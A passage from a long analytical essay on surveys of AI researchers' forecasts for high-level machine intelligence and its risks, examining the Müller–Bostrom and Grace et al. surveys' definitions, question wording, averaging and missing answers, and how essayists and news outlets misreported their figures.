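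Müller and Bostrom coined the term HLMI for a machine able to work in "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They did this to avoid familiar terms, such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which they thought would lead people to associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. They also avoided "human-level intelligence" because they found it elusive and expected it to provoke resistance. These precautions were sensible, but the letter partly undid them by giving the title of Bostrom's book, from which recipients could tell that he was writing about the dangers of superintelligence.

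Müller and Bostrom later thought the definition should have specified what "most" meant, and whether it counted professions or the people who work in them. A machine that could do only the few jobs that employ the most people might meet the definition if it counted people, but not if it counted professions. One anonymous respondent pointed out that "scientist" could count as one profession or as hundreds. Another thought that a bundle of narrow programs, one for medical diagnosis and another for legal work, might meet the definition without being generally intelligent. Rolf Pfeifer, a keynote speaker at PT-AI, was not sure what "most human professions" meant, since people keep inventing new ones.

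Mark Bishop, who had been on the PT-AI programme committee, read the definition much more strictly. He could imagine machines matching people in several separate professions, but he took HLMI to require one system that could manage most professions, and he could not seriously imagine an algorithm doing that. On his reading, the only possible answer to the date question was "never". So two respondents could agree completely about what machines would do and still give very different dates.

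Even Müller did not keep to the survey's definition, which required a machine to match a typical person in most professions. In his 2014 editorial, he reported the survey as a forecast of machine intelligence "that surpasses human ability in nearly all respects", a far more demanding standard that is closer to superintelligence.

### The four questions

After the definition, respondents answered four questions about AI:

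1. Which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI? They could tick any number of options, including "no method will ever contribute to this aim".
2. By what year would they see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI exists, assuming that science continues "without major negative disruption"? They chose a year from 2012 to 5000 for each probability, or ticked "never".
3. Assuming that HLMI will exist at some point, how likely is it that within 2 years, and within 30 years, machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions?
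4. Assuming again that HLMI will exist, how positive or negative would its overall impact on humanity be in the long run? They divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

Müller and Bostrom put the question about research approaches first to "prime" respondents. They hoped that people who had just thought about what HLMI would require would make better predictions. It is unknown whether this affected the dates people gave, because everyone saw the same questions in the same order. Müller and Bostrom also looked for a correlation between the approaches people favoured and their dates, but found no relevant one. Cognitive science was the most popular choice, at 48%. Artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, came fourth at 40%.

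The last question is easy to misread. Müller and Bostrom discussed the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", but they had asked about the impact of HLMI. A respondent could have been thinking about unemployment, or about military use of machines no more capable than people. Respondents also answered on the assumption that HLMI arrives. Someone who thought HLMI had a 50% chance of ever existing, and an 18% chance of causing existential catastrophe if it did, would put the overall chance of such a catastrophe at 9%.

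Several respondents objected to this part of the form. Tom Ziemke, another speaker at PT-AI, thought it odd to force people who did not believe in HLMI to assume that it would exist, and expected their answers to be hard to interpret. Sutton complained that the question about impact offered nothing to compare the outcome with, and treated good and bad as if they were the same for everyone. David Davenport's comment illustrates Sutton's second point. He thought superior machines would probably replace humanity, and that this was "probably a good thing". Human extinction is normally the clearest case of existential catastrophe, but someone with Davenport's values might rate it "extremely good".

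### The answers by group

The table gives each group's median answers to the questions about dates and about superintelligence.

| Group | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
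| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The pooled median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 2040, the same as the AGI group's median. The other three groups' medians fall between 2048 and 2050. The pooled median of a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI is also higher than the median in every group except AGI. Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, but the median answer among the most cited authors was a 50% chance.

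These dates don't all match those in Bostrom's book. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* reproduces the book's table, which gives the TOP100 dates as 2022, 2040 and 2075. Those are identical to the pooled dates, so someone may have copied the wrong row. If so, the mistake matters because it makes the date for an even chance ten years earlier for the group whose opinion carries the most prestige.

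For the impact of HLMI, Müller and Bostrom published means instead of medians:

| Group | Extremely good | Good on balance | Roughly neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

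The "one in three" in the abstract is the sum of the last two figures in the bottom row, 13% and 18%, or 31%. Existential catastrophe accounts for the 18%, a little over half of that total. Every group gave the two good outcomes together more probability than the two bad ones.

### How the conference groups shaped the total

The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 responses, or 68%, though they made up 36% of the people invited. The AGI group supplied 42% of all responses, which gave it the most influence on the pooled figures.

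This matters most for existential catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom called EETN and TOP100 the "technical" groups. EETN's 26 responses had a mean of 6%, and TOP100's 29 had a mean of 8%. Weighting each mean by its number of responses gives:

(26 × 6% + 29 × 8%) ÷ 55 ≈ 7%

The same calculation for the conference groups, PT-AI and AGI, gives about 22%. The published 18% falls between two quite different figures, much closer to the conference groups'. For all bad outcomes combined, the technical groups' mean is about 20%, so "one in three" would have been "one in five" if only their answers had been used.

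Other weightings are also defensible. Weighting the groups by the number of people invited would give a mean probability of catastrophe of about 12%, and weighting them equally would give 14%. None of these figures is the true one for AI researchers, because Müller and Bostrom did not choose the four groups to represent the whole field. But a writer who quotes 18% without naming the groups is using a weighting that resulted from response rates.

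The lower figure, a 7% chance of existential catastrophe, is still about one in fourteen, and few people would accept those odds for any other technology. It is the mean of only 55 responses from 350 invitations, so a few extreme answers could have raised or lowered it.

Müller and Bostrom contrasted the "technical" EETN and TOP100 groups with the "theoretical" PT-AI and AGI groups, but they also wrote that the vast majority of AGI participants did technical work. So technical experience alone can't explain why the AGI group's figure was three times TOP100's. Nor can enthusiasm for AI, since the PT-AI group was known for its doubts and still put the probability of catastrophe at 18%. People who chose to attend conferences where speakers discussed superintelligence may have thought more about how it could go wrong. They may also have been more worried to begin with, and the survey can't separate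 these two explanations.

### The missing "never" answers

Müller and Bostrom left out "never" answers when they calculated the median and mean dates they published. Two respondents ticked "never" for the 10% date, 7 for the 50% date and 28 (16.5% of all responses) for the 90% date.

Respondents could tick "never" for the 90% date without believing that HLMI is impossible. Someone who thought there was an 80% chance that people would eventually build it would have to tick "never", because the probability would not reach 90% in any year. "Never" should therefore be counted as later than any year when calculating the median.

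If everyone else named a year, the published median of 2075 falls between the 71st and 72nd of 142 answers. Adding the 28 answers that count as later than any year brings the total to 170 and moves the median to between the 85th and 86th, about 14 places further along. The median over all respondents would therefore be later than 2075 unless a cluster of people chose that exact year. Calculating how much later requires the individual answers. Müller and Bostrom promised to put these on their website, but the results page at PT-AI now gives only a reference to the paper.

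For the even-chance date, the 7 missing answers would move the middle by only three or four places, so 2040 is much less affected.

On the question about research approaches, 17.8% of responses, or about 30, included the option that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. Anyone who believed that should have ticked "never" for all three dates, but only two people did so for the 10% date. Many of the others may not have meant the option literally, or they may have left the dates blank, in which case the medians exclude more sceptics than the count of "never" answers suggests.

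### The people who did not answer

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would ignore the survey. They quoted Dreyfus's refusal, with permission, as characteristic. He told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all work in AI, and that even writing such a questionnaire was biased and a waste of time.

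Dreyfus refused to take part in the survey because of his well-known opinion on its subject, so the results left out his view. Other sceptics, such as Bishop and Ziemke, did take part and complained in the comments.

To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to respond. Three replied, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100. Müller and Bostrom left out the AGI group because it already appeared biased in the opposite direction, towards HLMI, and EETN because they had reached its members through a mailing list and could not tell who had answered.

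Müller and Bostrom compared the three late replies with the answers they already had. The two late respondents from TOP100 expected HLMI much sooner than their group did. The published differences imply that their average date for an even chance of HLMI was 2025, 25 years before the group's median. The PT-AI respondent gave a date later than the group's median but earlier than its mean. Counting from the group's mean gives 2083 for an even chance, but counting from its median gives 2103, so at least one of the published figures for this person must be wrong.

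Müller and Bostrom concluded that the sample was too small for confident judgement, but that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later. Both statements are accurate, but the lack of support is nearly worthless as evidence because only three of the 28 people they pressed replied. Three replies could have revealed only an enormous bias, and the 25 people who ignored them again would presumably include anyone who felt as strongly as Dreyfus did. Müller and Bostrom also reported this comparison only for the dates, so it offers no evidence on whether non-respondents were more or less worried about catastrophe.

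### Perception and prediction

Müller and Bostrom stressed that their aim was to "gauge the perception, not to get well-founded predictions", and advised readers to treat the results with some caution. They began the paper by acknowledging that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and tend to place events about 25 years ahead, regardless of when the predictions are made.

Müller and Bostrom were less careful in the abstract of the 2014 version, also titled *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, where they wrote that the results showed "an agreement among experts" that AI would probably reach human ability around 2040–2050. A median can't show agreement, because the answers on either side of it may be far apart. Answers for the even-chance date had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean) of 153 years. A few dates centuries away can produce a figure that large,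 so it exaggerates how far apart most respondents were, but it still doesn't suggest agreement.

At the end of the full paper, Müller and Bostrom argued that the experts' views were reason enough to research the effects of superintelligence before it was too late. They then offered a more modest argument that did not depend on the survey. They said they knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity.

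Bostrom thought the survey's medians put too little probability on HLMI arriving late. In a passage that a reader quoted in the discussion of *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he wrote that a 10% chance of no HLMI by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low. Counting the 28 "never" answers would have made the survey's 90% date later, and so closer to his view.

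## The 2016 survey of conference authors and the effect of question wording

Katja Grace and four colleagues surveyed a single population, whereas Müller and Bostrom had pooled four groups recruited in different ways. The population was everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences, so outsiders could check who belonged to it. In May and June 2016, Grace and her colleagues emailed 1,634 of these researchers and offered payment for a survey that took about 12 minutes. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic. They received 352 responses.

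Grace, Salvatier and colleagues released the results as a preprint, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and published them in a journal under the same title (2018). In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace wrote that the paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. She ran the survey again in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

Twelve minutes was too short to answer every question, so each respondent received a random selection. A figure from the survey is therefore often based on answers from well under 352 people. Because respondents also saw randomly chosen versions of a question, a large difference between the answers to two versions is probably due to the wording and not to the kind of people who answered.

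### The main results

Grace and her colleagues defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions".

| Question in 2016 | Result | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| When will HLMI arrive? | 10% chance in 9 years, 50% in 45 years | 259 |
| When could machines do every occupation? | 10% chance in 20 years, 50% in 122 years | 97 |
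| How likely are machines vastly better than people within 2 years of HLMI? | Median 10% | 213 |
| And within 30 years of HLMI? | Median 50% | 214 |
| Should society give AI safety research more priority? | 48% said more, 12% said less | 167 |

The counts come from a 2024 preprint on the repeat surveys, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues), and its journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025). For the two questions about dates, the counts include any answers that the team later discarded as invalid.

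Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. The median probabilities were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". These add up to only 80% because each median was calculated separately. Grace and colleagues did not report how many people answered this question.

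This 5% is a median, whereas Müller and Bostrom's 18% is a mean, so the lower figure does not show that researchers had become calmer. In the 2022 repeat, the same question produced a median of 5% and a mean of 14%, so the choice of average alone can account for most of the difference. The outcome's label had also changed, from "existential catastrophe" to "e.g. human extinction".

The result on safety research depends on how respondents understood the term. The form defined it as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, not at improving their capabilities. Its four examples were making algorithms easier for people to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formally verifying AI systems, and working on policy. A respondent could want more work on interpretability while caring nothing about research on existential risks. With 167 answers, chance alone could also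 move the 48% by about 8 percentage points either way.

### Russell's argument

Grace and her colleagues showed some respondents an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument about the danger of highly advanced AI. Its central claim is that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", so a capable machine could do great harm while pursuing the goal that people had given it. They then asked three questions about the problem. Grace and colleagues printed these answers, again without saying how many people gave them:

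| Does it point at an important problem? | How valuable is work on it now, compared with other problems in the field? | How hard is it, compared with other problems in the field? |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem: 11% | Much less valuable: 22% | Much easier: 7% |
| Not an important problem: 19% | Less valuable: 41% | Easier: 19% |
| Moderately important: 31% | As valuable: 28% | As hard: 42% |
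| Important: 34% | More valuable: 7% | Harder: 23% |
| Among the most important in the field: 5% | Much more valuable: 1.4% | Much harder: 10% |

70% of respondents thought that Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems, and about 8% thought it was more valuable. A writer could accurately quote the 70% to show that researchers shared Russell's concern, or the 63% to show that they shared Andrew Ng's lack of urgency.

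The 63% figure supports Ng's position less than it appears to. He had called work on the problem unproductive, but respondents only compared its value with that of other problems in their field. Someone who ranked it below speech recognition might still have wanted a few people to do it. Scott Alexander thought sceptics and believers agreed on something close to this. But the survey does not support any claim that most researchers saw the problem as urgent.

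By 2023, 54% of respondents put the problem in the top two categories of importance, up from 39%. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems.

### Where the 45 years comes from

The survey's 45-year figure came from combining respondents' forecasts and need not match any individual's answer. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points to show how the probability of HLMI rose over time, then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

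An average of this kind can describe a belief that nobody holds. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving within 20 years and another gives it a 10% chance, their average is 50%, which is neither researcher's estimate.

Averaging has the greatest effect on early dates. If one respondent in ten were certain that machines would soon do everything, and the other nine gave it no chance, the average would already be 10%. This seems to have happened with the answers on full automation. The averaged curves put a 10% chance at 20 years, but the median respondent who named a year for a 10% chance said 50 years. For an even chance, the two methods give closer results, 122 and 100 years.

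For HLMI, the median and the averaged curves give similar even-chance dates. Grace and colleagues gave their median as 2057 when they compared their results with a 2017 survey by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, which asked an almost identical question. The averaged curves give 2061.

The 45-year average also hides a regional difference. The even-chance date was 30 years away for the 68 respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 74 years away for the 64 who took theirs in North America. Seniority and number of citations did not predict respondents' dates.

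### Every task or every occupation

The largest effect came from asking some respondents when society would reach "full automation of labor" instead of when HLMI would arrive, a change that should hardly have mattered. Full automation meant the point when "all occupations are fully automatable", so that for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Most respondents were asked about HLMI, and a smaller group about full automation. The even-chance date was 45 years away for HLMI and 122 years away for full automation, which is rounded to 120 in the abstract.

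Full automation should not come later than HLMI, because every occupation consists of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, plans and performs operations, and reassures families. If unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the surgeon's job and every other job. If anything, full automation should come first, because HLMI also covers tasks that nobody does for a living and requires machines that can already do the work, whereas full automation requires only that people could build them.

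The answers for AI research are equally hard to reconcile with the 45 years. Respondents gave dates for four particular occupations before they considered all of them together. Grace and colleagues published these by region:

| Years until an even chance of automation | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
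| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| All occupations | 131 | 169 | 104 |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have to include the ability to do AI research. Yet respondents in every region put the automation of AI researchers at least 80 years away, while the sample as a whole expected HLMI in 45. Asian respondents' forecasts also had machines taking over all occupations five years before they took over AI research, which is impossible. Only 97 people answered this part of the survey, and dividing them by region leaves small groups, so the five-year discrepancy may be chance. The 77-year gap between HLMI and the full automation of labor is much harder to attribute to chance.

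The 2017 preprint also printed three of these rows under the wrong labels, so surgeons appeared to lose their jobs decades before truck drivers. The journal version corrected the error.

The repeats removed any remaining suspicion that the gap between the milestones was a fluke of 2016:

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Answers | Even chance of full automation | Answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
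| 2016 | 2061 | 259 | 2138 | 97 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 461 | 2164 | 202 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 1,714 | 2116 | 774 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues wrote in the 2024 preprint that they did not know why the dates differed. They suggested several possible explanations, and which date to believe depends on which explanation is right.

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Anyone who expected a war or a collapse would therefore give a later date for full automation. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 30% chance of a disaster that ends progress for good. Her overall probability of full automation reaches 50% only at the date by which she thinks it about 71% likely without the disaster (0.7 × 71% ≈ 50%). That could add decades to her estimate. This difference in wording could reconcile the two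 dates, but only if many researchers thought such a disaster fairly likely.

The order of the questions may also have mattered. Respondents who were asked about full automation had just thought about surgeons and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. In 2023 the most common suggestions were computing and mathematical jobs, the respondents' own line of work. Someone who has just pictured a hard case may give a later, more carefully considered date for "all occupations" than someone who reads "every task" without picturing a particular job.

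Or respondents may have misread the question. After testing it on researchers, the team suspected that some thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have given a later date because they estimated when employers would replace their staff, not when machines could do the work. The wording in 2022 and 2023 included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and the gap remained, so this second misreading is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

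The surveys don't show which of these explanations is right, because the two versions differed in several ways. To find out, the team would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by putting the assumption about disruption before both questions. Until someone does that, there is no good reason to treat either 45 or 122 years as the researchers' forecast and dismiss the other.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

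Grace and her colleagues also used two versions of every question about dates. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents said how many years it would take for the probability of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they gave the probability that the event would happen within each of three periods.

Each version should yield the same date from the same beliefs. Suppose a researcher gets the fixed-years version and gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 20 years and 40% within 40 years. She has not named an even-chance date, so the team has to work one out. They fit a gamma distribution, a family of curves that can rise slowly at first and level off towards 100%. One such curve passes through almost exactly these points:

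P(HLMI within *t* years) = 1 − (1 + *t*/29) × e^(−*t*/29)

The curve gives a 5% chance at 10 years, 15% at 20 years and 40% at 40 years, and it reaches 50% at about 49 years. Someone who answered in 2016 would therefore count as expecting an even chance by 2065.

If she got the fixed-probabilities version instead and her beliefs were the same, she should say about 15 years for a 10% chance, 49 years for 50% and 113 years for 90%. The team would fit the same curve and arrive at the same date.

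In practice, respondents who named years gave earlier dates than those who named probabilities, and Grace and colleagues found some effect of this kind in all their questions about dates. They plotted the two HLMI forecasts for 2016 without printing the even-chance dates, but one of their regressions estimates the difference after allowing for region, seniority, citations and gender. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities version, in which respondents named years, was −0.34 on a logarithmic scale. Since e^(−0.34) is about 0.71, these respondents put HLMI roughly 29% fewer years away, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 49%.

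The effect was larger in 2023. Respondents who named years put the even-chance date for HLMI 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. The form of the question therefore made a difference of 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

One possible reason is that asking for the year by which an event has a 90% chance of happening invites people to assume it will happen and think only about when, while asking for its probability within 10 years lets them start from zero. The arithmetic may also contribute, because the fixed-years version covered no more than 50 years. For the half of respondents who received that version, an estimate such as 122 years comes from extending a curve far beyond any answer they gave.

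Grace and colleagues disclosed in the 2024 preprint that the longest period in the HLMI question was 40 years, not the 50 used for the other milestones. This was a mistake in the earlier surveys, which they kept so that the results would remain comparable.

As nobody knew which version produced better forecasts, the team gave them equal weight. The 45-year figure therefore combines two sets of answers that disagree. Müller and Bostrom had used only fixed probabilities, the version that gives earlier dates, and a less demanding definition of HLMI. Both differences would make their dates earlier than those of 2016 even if researchers' opinions had not changed, so the move from their pooled 2040 to 2061 is not evidence that researchers had become more cautious.

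### Extrapolating from progress so far

The team estimated the date in a third way, without asking for a forecast. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered 20% of the distance in 5 years, the remaining 80% would take another 20 years at the same rate.

Grace and colleagues report that the median projection in 2023 was 19 years. That year, the direct question about HLMI gave 24 years, and the one about full automation gave 93. The projection is closer to the HLMI figure, but it was for particular areas, such as computer vision, and HLMI would have to wait for the slowest area. On the other hand, the method assumes a constant rate of progress, and most respondents said that progress in their area had been speeding up.

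### Three questions about an intelligence explosion

Alexander had argued that sceptics and believers really disagreed about how quickly AI would advance once it reached human level. The 2016 survey approached this from three directions, and the answers ranged from unlikely to roughly even:

- The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of HLMI.
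- The median chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase within those two years was 20%, from 225 answers.
- For the argument that AI doing its own research would set off an explosion of progress, the median answer was that it had an "about even" chance of being broadly correct, from 232 answers.

These are different claims, so wording explains only part of the spread. The argument in the last question, for example, allows up to five years and requires progress to become more than ten times faster. But all three questions were attempts to measure belief in an intelligence explosion, and a writer could make researchers look either dismissive or evenly split by choosing which one to cite.

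On the last question, 12% of respondents in 2016 called the argument quite likely to be right, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues wrote that a majority had rated the argument about even or higher since 2016, but the rounded 2016 figures for those answers add up to exactly 50%.

Over 30 years, the median estimates were a 50% chance of vastly superior machines and an 80% chance of dramatically faster progress. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey also gave a median of 50% for vastly superior machines.

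### Four questions about catastrophe

The 2016 survey had only one question about catastrophe, in which respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. When the team repeated the survey, they also asked directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They used two versions of this question in 2022 and three in 2023, and showed each respondent only one. The table shows the 2023 results, with the older question in the top row.

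| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an extremely bad outcome (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 9% | 38% | 2,704 |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16% | 47% | 1,321 |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14% | 41% | 655 |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19% | 51% | 661 |

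The medians are all 5% or 10%, as they were in 2022. AI Impacts concluded that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, however the question is worded. This result is much more stable than the dates.

The answers are still not quite consistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Terrorists might, for instance, design a virus using an AI that they fully control. The probability of extinction from loss of control should therefore be lower than the probability of extinction from AI advances in general, but the median answer was twice as high. Describing a particular route to extinction probably made it easier to imagine.

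The doubling of the median exaggerates how far opinion moved. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, but because that took it past half, the median moved from one popular round number to the next.

Because respondents tend to choose round numbers, the median can stay the same even when opinions shift. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%. An unchanged median across different question wordings is therefore only moderate evidence that the wording had no effect.

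In 2023 the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% when respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. When they gave a single probability of extinction or disempowerment, the mean was 16%. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because it also covers other extremely bad outcomes and assumes that HLMI arrives. Respondents may give less to each outcome when they have to divide 100% among five. In 2022 the two means were much closer, at 14% and 16%, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

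### Example odds, and an example that changed nothing

One change of wording had no detectable effect. In 2023 the team gave half of those who answered the safety research question an extra example, about finding and reducing bias in AI models. This might have attracted researchers who cared about fairness and not about extinction. With 1,329 answers, Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions. Overall, 70% of respondents wanted more priority for such research. Both versions included the more controversial example, long-term existential risk, so the test could not measure the effect of including it.

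The team also did not test the kind of change that might affect the 5% most, such as showing respondents the odds of some unlikely events before they answered. Grace and colleagues cited an experiment in which Ezra Karger and others asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI. Graduates who first saw such examples gave far lower estimates than the rest, by a factor of nearly a million in the extreme case. People who rarely deal with small probabilities may write "5%" when they only mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

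AI researchers work with probabilities more than most college graduates do, and Grace and colleagues thought this might make them less susceptible to the wording effect. They also pointed out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures, though they should have given lower ones if familiarity with small probabilities reduced estimates. But those respondents may have thought more about AI risk because it already worried them. Giving the example odds to a random half of the respondents would be a better test.

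## How the essays reported the survey numbers

Essayists had to summarize the surveys' tables in a sentence or two, and often changed their meaning. These changes were small, such as writing "believe" instead of "give a probability of", but most made the experts seem more certain or more alarmed than they were. How much this matters depends on what claim the essayist used the number to support.

### Urban's dates

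Tim Urban reported the Müller–Bostrom survey at length in the second part of his Wait But Why series. He quoted the question about dates in full and gave the pooled medians correctly: 2022 for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. He wrote that the median participant thought HLMI was more likely than not within 25 years, which is a fair reading.

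Urban presented the dates as forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI at least as capable as a human "across the board", but respondents had given dates for a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. That is a lower standard, and they might well have given later dates for AGI as Urban defined it. He also wrote that Müller and Bostrom had questioned "hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences". Müller and Bostrom had invited 549 people and received 170 responses, 55 of which came from the Greek association and the list of most cited authors rather than from conferences.

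Urban wrote that over half the experts were almost certain AGI would arrive within a teenage reader's lifetime, because the median date for a 90% chance was 2075. But that median excludes the 28 "never" answers. If the other 142 responses all named a year, about 71 named 2075 or earlier, which is 42% of all 170 responses. The share could be higher if many people chose 2075 itself.

Urban cited another poll as support, taken by the author James Barrat at an annual AGI conference. In it, 42% expected AGI by 2030, another 25% by 2050, 20% by 2100 and 10% later, while 2% said never. Urban called this "pretty similar" to Müller and Bostrom's survey and found the 2% striking. That figure would be more striking from a different audience, since people who think AGI is impossible have little reason to attend a conference about building it. The largest group in Müller and Bostrom's survey also came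 mainly from an AGI conference, so the results were similar partly because both polls sampled the same community.

Urban's date for superintelligence was his own estimate, as he acknowledged. The survey's median estimates were a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within 30 years. From these, he guessed that the chance would reach 50% after 20 years, and he added 20 years to the 2040 date for HLMI to get 2060. He thought a large portion of the experts would find this very reasonable. The same method gives 2080 for the most cited authors, whose median estimates were 2050 for HLMI and a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. With the later date, superintelligence might still arrive within his readers' lifetimes, as he argued, but only for the younger ones. A reader who was 15 in 2015 would be 80 in 2080.

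In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) recommended using the most cited authors' date of 2050 rather than the pooled date of 2040, because the pooled figure included people who were mostly not AI scientists. He added that the difference was not big. His advice is good, but his reason is slightly off. The theorists, who best fit his description of non-scientists, had a median of 2048. The AGI group brought the pooled median down to 2040, and most of its members did technical work.

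Muehlhauser had already followed his own advice in his World Economic Forum article of December 2014. He used only the answers of the top-cited scientists, quoted the definition of HLMI, and reported that they strongly expected it this century but found it very hard to say when. His summary roughly matched the group's answers but omitted that only 29 of its 100 members had replied.

Urban at first reported the question about good and bad outcomes carefully. He described the 52% for good outcomes and the 31% for bad ones as mean probabilities, and noted that they concerned AGI, not superintelligence. He then concluded that the experts were "pretty sure this will be a huge deal", apparently because only 17% was left for a neutral outcome. But an outcome could be "on balance good" without being a huge deal. Respondents gave the two extreme outcomes, which do imply a huge deal, a combined average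 of 42%, and the most cited authors gave them only 28%.

### A probability becomes a headcount

In his May 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander wrote that "on average, 75% believe" superintelligence will follow within thirty years of human-level AI. The 75% is a median probability. It means that at least half the respondents put the chance at 75% or higher, and it leaves open how many thought superintelligence more likely than not. That share could be anything from half of them to all of them. A corrected sentence might read:

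At least half the respondents gave superintelligence a 75% chance or better of following within thirty years, though the median among the most cited researchers was 50%.

This would have supported Alexander's argument just as well. He claimed that sceptics and believers did not disagree much about when human-level AI would arrive, and that claim does not depend on three quarters of researchers holding any particular belief.

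The Epoch Times also mistook a mean probability for a share of experts. In the passage that DaveS7 copied to Slashdot on 24 May 2015, it reported that "a full 18 percent" of 170 leading experts believed superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe. The mean could have been 18% whether none of the respondents expected a catastrophe or about a third did.

A single respondent could have given some probability to all five outcomes, but Slashdot's readers took the percentages as shares of respondents. One called the minority "shockingly large". Another added up the percentages for the three middle outcomes, from "on balance good" to "on balance bad", and insulted the 58% of respondents who had supposedly chosen them.

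Sophos, a computer security company, published *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015) three days later. That article prompted *18% of experts claim AI will likely lead to end of humanity*, which That's Nonsense published the same day. That's Nonsense also inflated the sample, reporting a survey of 550 leading experts, which is roughly the number Müller and Bostrom had invited. The 18% was a mean estimate, not a share of the experts, but as reported it implied about 31 alarmed experts in the Epoch Times and 99 in That's Nonsense. The That's Nonsense headline also had the experts claiming that AI would "likely" end humanity, while the text said "possibly".

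A correct sentence would not necessarily have made the story less alarming, since an average probability of 18% for existential catastrophe is startling from people who study AI. But it would have suggested a different picture of the field. The Epoch Times described a small group of doomsayers and a majority who saw no such danger, whereas the real answers could have come from a field in which many people had some fear and few thought existential catastrophe likely.

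Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*, seems to have avoided the error. Katja Grace's summary for *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* presents the number as a probability, saying that the surveyed researchers "in aggregate" gave superintelligence a 75% chance within 30 years. Years later, AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* included a chart with one column for each of 355 researchers in a later survey, showing how that person divided the chances between good and bad outcomes. The chart makes the mistake hard to make because readers can get a headcount by counting columns.

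### Human-level AI becomes superintelligence

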